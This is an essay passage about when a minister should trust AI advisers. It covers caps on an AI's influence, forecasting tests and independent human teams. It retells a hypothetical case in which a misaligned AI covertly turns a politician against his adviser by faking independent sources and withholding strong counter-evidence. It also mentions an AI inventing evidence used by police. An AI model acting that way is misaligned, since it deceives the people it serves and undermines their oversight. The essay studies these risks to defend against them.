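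Fudenberg and Liang show that the official can control the risk by limiting the share of patients the AI can affect. Suppose only 25% need treatment, and the AI can single out just 1% of patients. It can then get at most 1% treated unnecessarily. It can't persuade the official to treat everyone else, because even if all the patients in need were among them, only about a quarter would benefit. But the limit also means that an honest AI can help only 1%. And it works less well when about half of patients need treatment, because the AI could then get either the 1% or the other 99% treated. A minister could set a similar limit by letting unverified advice decide no more than, say, 5% of her budget.

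### Making advisers more trustworthy

So far the minister has taken the 10% as given. Forethought and other writers on "AI for epistemics" want to build advisers for which a lower figure would be justified.

Forethought considers forecasting the most promising case. It expects AI to speed up the development of forecasting tools without serious difficulty in defining a good answer, and expects good tools to earn trust through an impressive track record that outsiders can read. Developers could also train models only on text from before a certain date and test them on what happened afterwards. In its 2024 essay, Forethought imagined cut-offs three, 30 or even 300 years in the past. A model trained only on text up to 1996 could forecast the results of that year's nurse visits, and researchers could check its forecast today.

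This would be the most direct test yet of thirty-year advice, but it is hard to do. Websites revise old articles, so training text dated before the cut-off can contain later information. For earlier cut-offs, developers would need to generate much of the text with present-day models, whose training data includes what happened afterwards. The test would show which ways of reasoning work over thirty years, but not whether the minister's own adviser uses them when nobody can check.

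Forethought proposed a companion test for misleading advice. One team makes an AI forecaster as subtly misleading as it can, and researchers check whether people who consult it notice or end up with terrible forecasts. If people don't notice, it would be safest to assume that an AI with its own agenda could fool them too.

AI could also help the minister question human experts. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that someone consulting a doctor, a lawyer or a broker could have an AI explain the jargon, look for conflicts of interest and propose questions to ask.

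One reason to start now is that early choices may last. People come to trust the tools they already use, and those who start with poor methods may be unable to tell which new methods are better. People may also accept a strict method more readily before they learn that it contradicts their views. But Forethought expects many technical improvements to stop mattering within a couple of years, as developers with more computing power overtake them. Habits, institutions and reputations seem more likely to last than any particular tool.

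Undeserved trust can also last, which Forethought calls "trust lock-in". For example, a mediocre tool might arrive first, win a large audience and then recommend itself over better rivals. Forethought doubts that building tools earlier makes this more likely, since some tool will be first in any case. It does concede that building useful tools will eventually be easier than getting people to trust the right ones and making sure those tools are accurate where the truth is hard to verify.

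This concession considerably weakens the hopeful case. When a reader asked whether people would trust the models not to be subtly biased, Forethought replied that developers would partly find out as they went and could then fix the problems. That only works for biases somebody discovers. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a tool that rates public figures on how reliable their past statements were, but notes that unreliable figures would have a reason to call the ratings unreliable, and perhaps to launch rival tools. The minister would then have to decide which rating tool to believe.

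### When the adviser also controls the inbox

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an AI safety forum, also starts from the observation that people come to trust useful tools, but its conclusion is gloomier. It describes a hypothetical politician whose AI wants him to distrust a longtime human adviser. The politician has listened to the AI ever since he ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, he hears doubts about the adviser from his chief of staff, a think-tank report and voters' letters, all of which trace back to the AI. When he asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest it can find.

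This is a story rather than evidence, and it assumes a hostile AI that outperforms people at all remote work. But the politician's trust is reasonable at every step. He relies on the AI because it has usually been right, and he doesn't check this claim because it looks no different from the AI's other claims.

The essay also argues that people who distrust their AI will work more slowly and lose out to people who don't. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* likewise expects it to become less and less competitive to avoid deferring to AI as systems improve. (Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be untrustworthy.)

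The rule above has the same tendency. If the adviser improves until its honest advice on the buildings is worth 200 healthy years instead of 100, the threshold rises from 6.25% to 200 / 1,700, or about 12%. The minister should then follow the advice at p = 10%, although the adviser is no more trustworthy than before. She can partly correct for this by raising both p and L, because a more capable adviser might also steer her more effectively.

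### The comparison with human advisers

One reader commented on the essay that politicians have always had technical advisers who were not fully trustworthy, because they exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political leanings. Politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but this "has not been deadly to democracies". The reader expected AI advisers to cause similar trouble, unless events became so confusing that politicians couldn't follow them even with advisers arguing on both sides.

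The essay's author answered that human advisers have had difficulty influencing many decision-makers at once, and that the politician still did nearly all the work of judging their motives and whether their claims were true. An AI that summarises the politician's documents and conversations takes over some of that work, and it can serve everyone else in the building too. The reader agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to systems as capable as the author had in mind, but thought the danger lay in the systems' competence rather than their persuasiveness.

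The two therefore disagreed mainly about how capable an AI must be to pose the danger. The comparison with human advisers is reassuring for a ministry where the AI writes one briefing and people do the rest, but much less so where the same AI also sorts the minister's mail and drafts her critics' memos. Surviving bad advice is also a low standard, since a democracy can survive a health budget that deprives people of thousands of years of healthy life.

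Another commenter described a recent British case. Police banned the fans of an Israeli football club from a match, citing, among other evidence, an earlier visit by the team to the UK. AI had invented the visit. The police chief apologised and later resigned. Outsiders could discover the error because anyone can look up whether a match took place, but they did so only after the police had imposed the ban.

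Some of the protection that human advisers offered could be rebuilt. Forethought suggested giving AI companies, governments and opposition parties access to powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. This would work better if they didn't all use the same model.

### Rules for partial reliance

The minister can ask the adviser for reasons and sources that her staff can check, rather than for a verdict. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* recommends that an AI state which evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting studies and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. Those conditions may help her most. If the adviser says that screening comes first unless fewer than half of invited women attend, her staff can look up the attendance.

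Checking advice with AI costs a modest amount of money. Forethought estimates that having AI flag misleading rhetoric sentence by sentence would cost between $1 and several hundred dollars for about thirty pages, or an hour's reading. At that rate, checking a four-page briefing would cost between about 13 cents and tens of dollars. Staff time is a larger expense, and the checks may give false reassurance. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites research in which people either ignored complex explanations or trusted a system more merely because it gave one. A model's stated reasons may also be a rationalisation that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

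Parts of this approach are already in use. On the social network X, bots now write some of the notes that add context to misleading posts, and a note appears only if readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Early prototypes of reliability ratings also exist. A system for tracing every claim to its original evidence is still only a design, and Forethought warns that an AI's errors could accumulate along the chain of sources.

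Alternatively, she can limit unchecked advice to reversible choices. She then loses the adviser's help on large, permanent decisions, where good advice might matter most. Many reversible choices can also add up to something she can't reverse. If her staff gradually lose the ability to judge trials, she may need years to replace the adviser's work, even though she can cancel its contract in a day. She should therefore consider that loss when deciding whether to use the adviser routinely, as well as judging each choice separately. The evidence for limiting advice to reversible choices is so far theoretical. Fudenberg and Liang analyse a related limit mathematically, and Redwood Research expects people to defer to AI on some tasks while keeping control of others.

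She can also reserve some decisions for people who don't use the adviser. Redwood Research would keep humans in charge of long-term decisions about values even after handing AI nearly all the work of managing the risks AI poses. Those people would need their own sources, such as the protected collections of human-vetted material, or "knowledge sanctuaries," that *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* proposes. The ministry would have to pay for a second team, which would work more slowly and might decide worse. Keeping the team independent would also be hard, because its members would still read news and memos that AI had helped to write. Researchers have kept control groups away from AI during experiments, but a ministry would have to keep its team away from AI for years.

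The minister gives up least by following this rule on moral questions, where she has no grounds for expecting to gain from deferring to the adviser. She could still lose a lot by deferring, because a slanted view of how to weigh one group's health against another's would affect every budget she sets.
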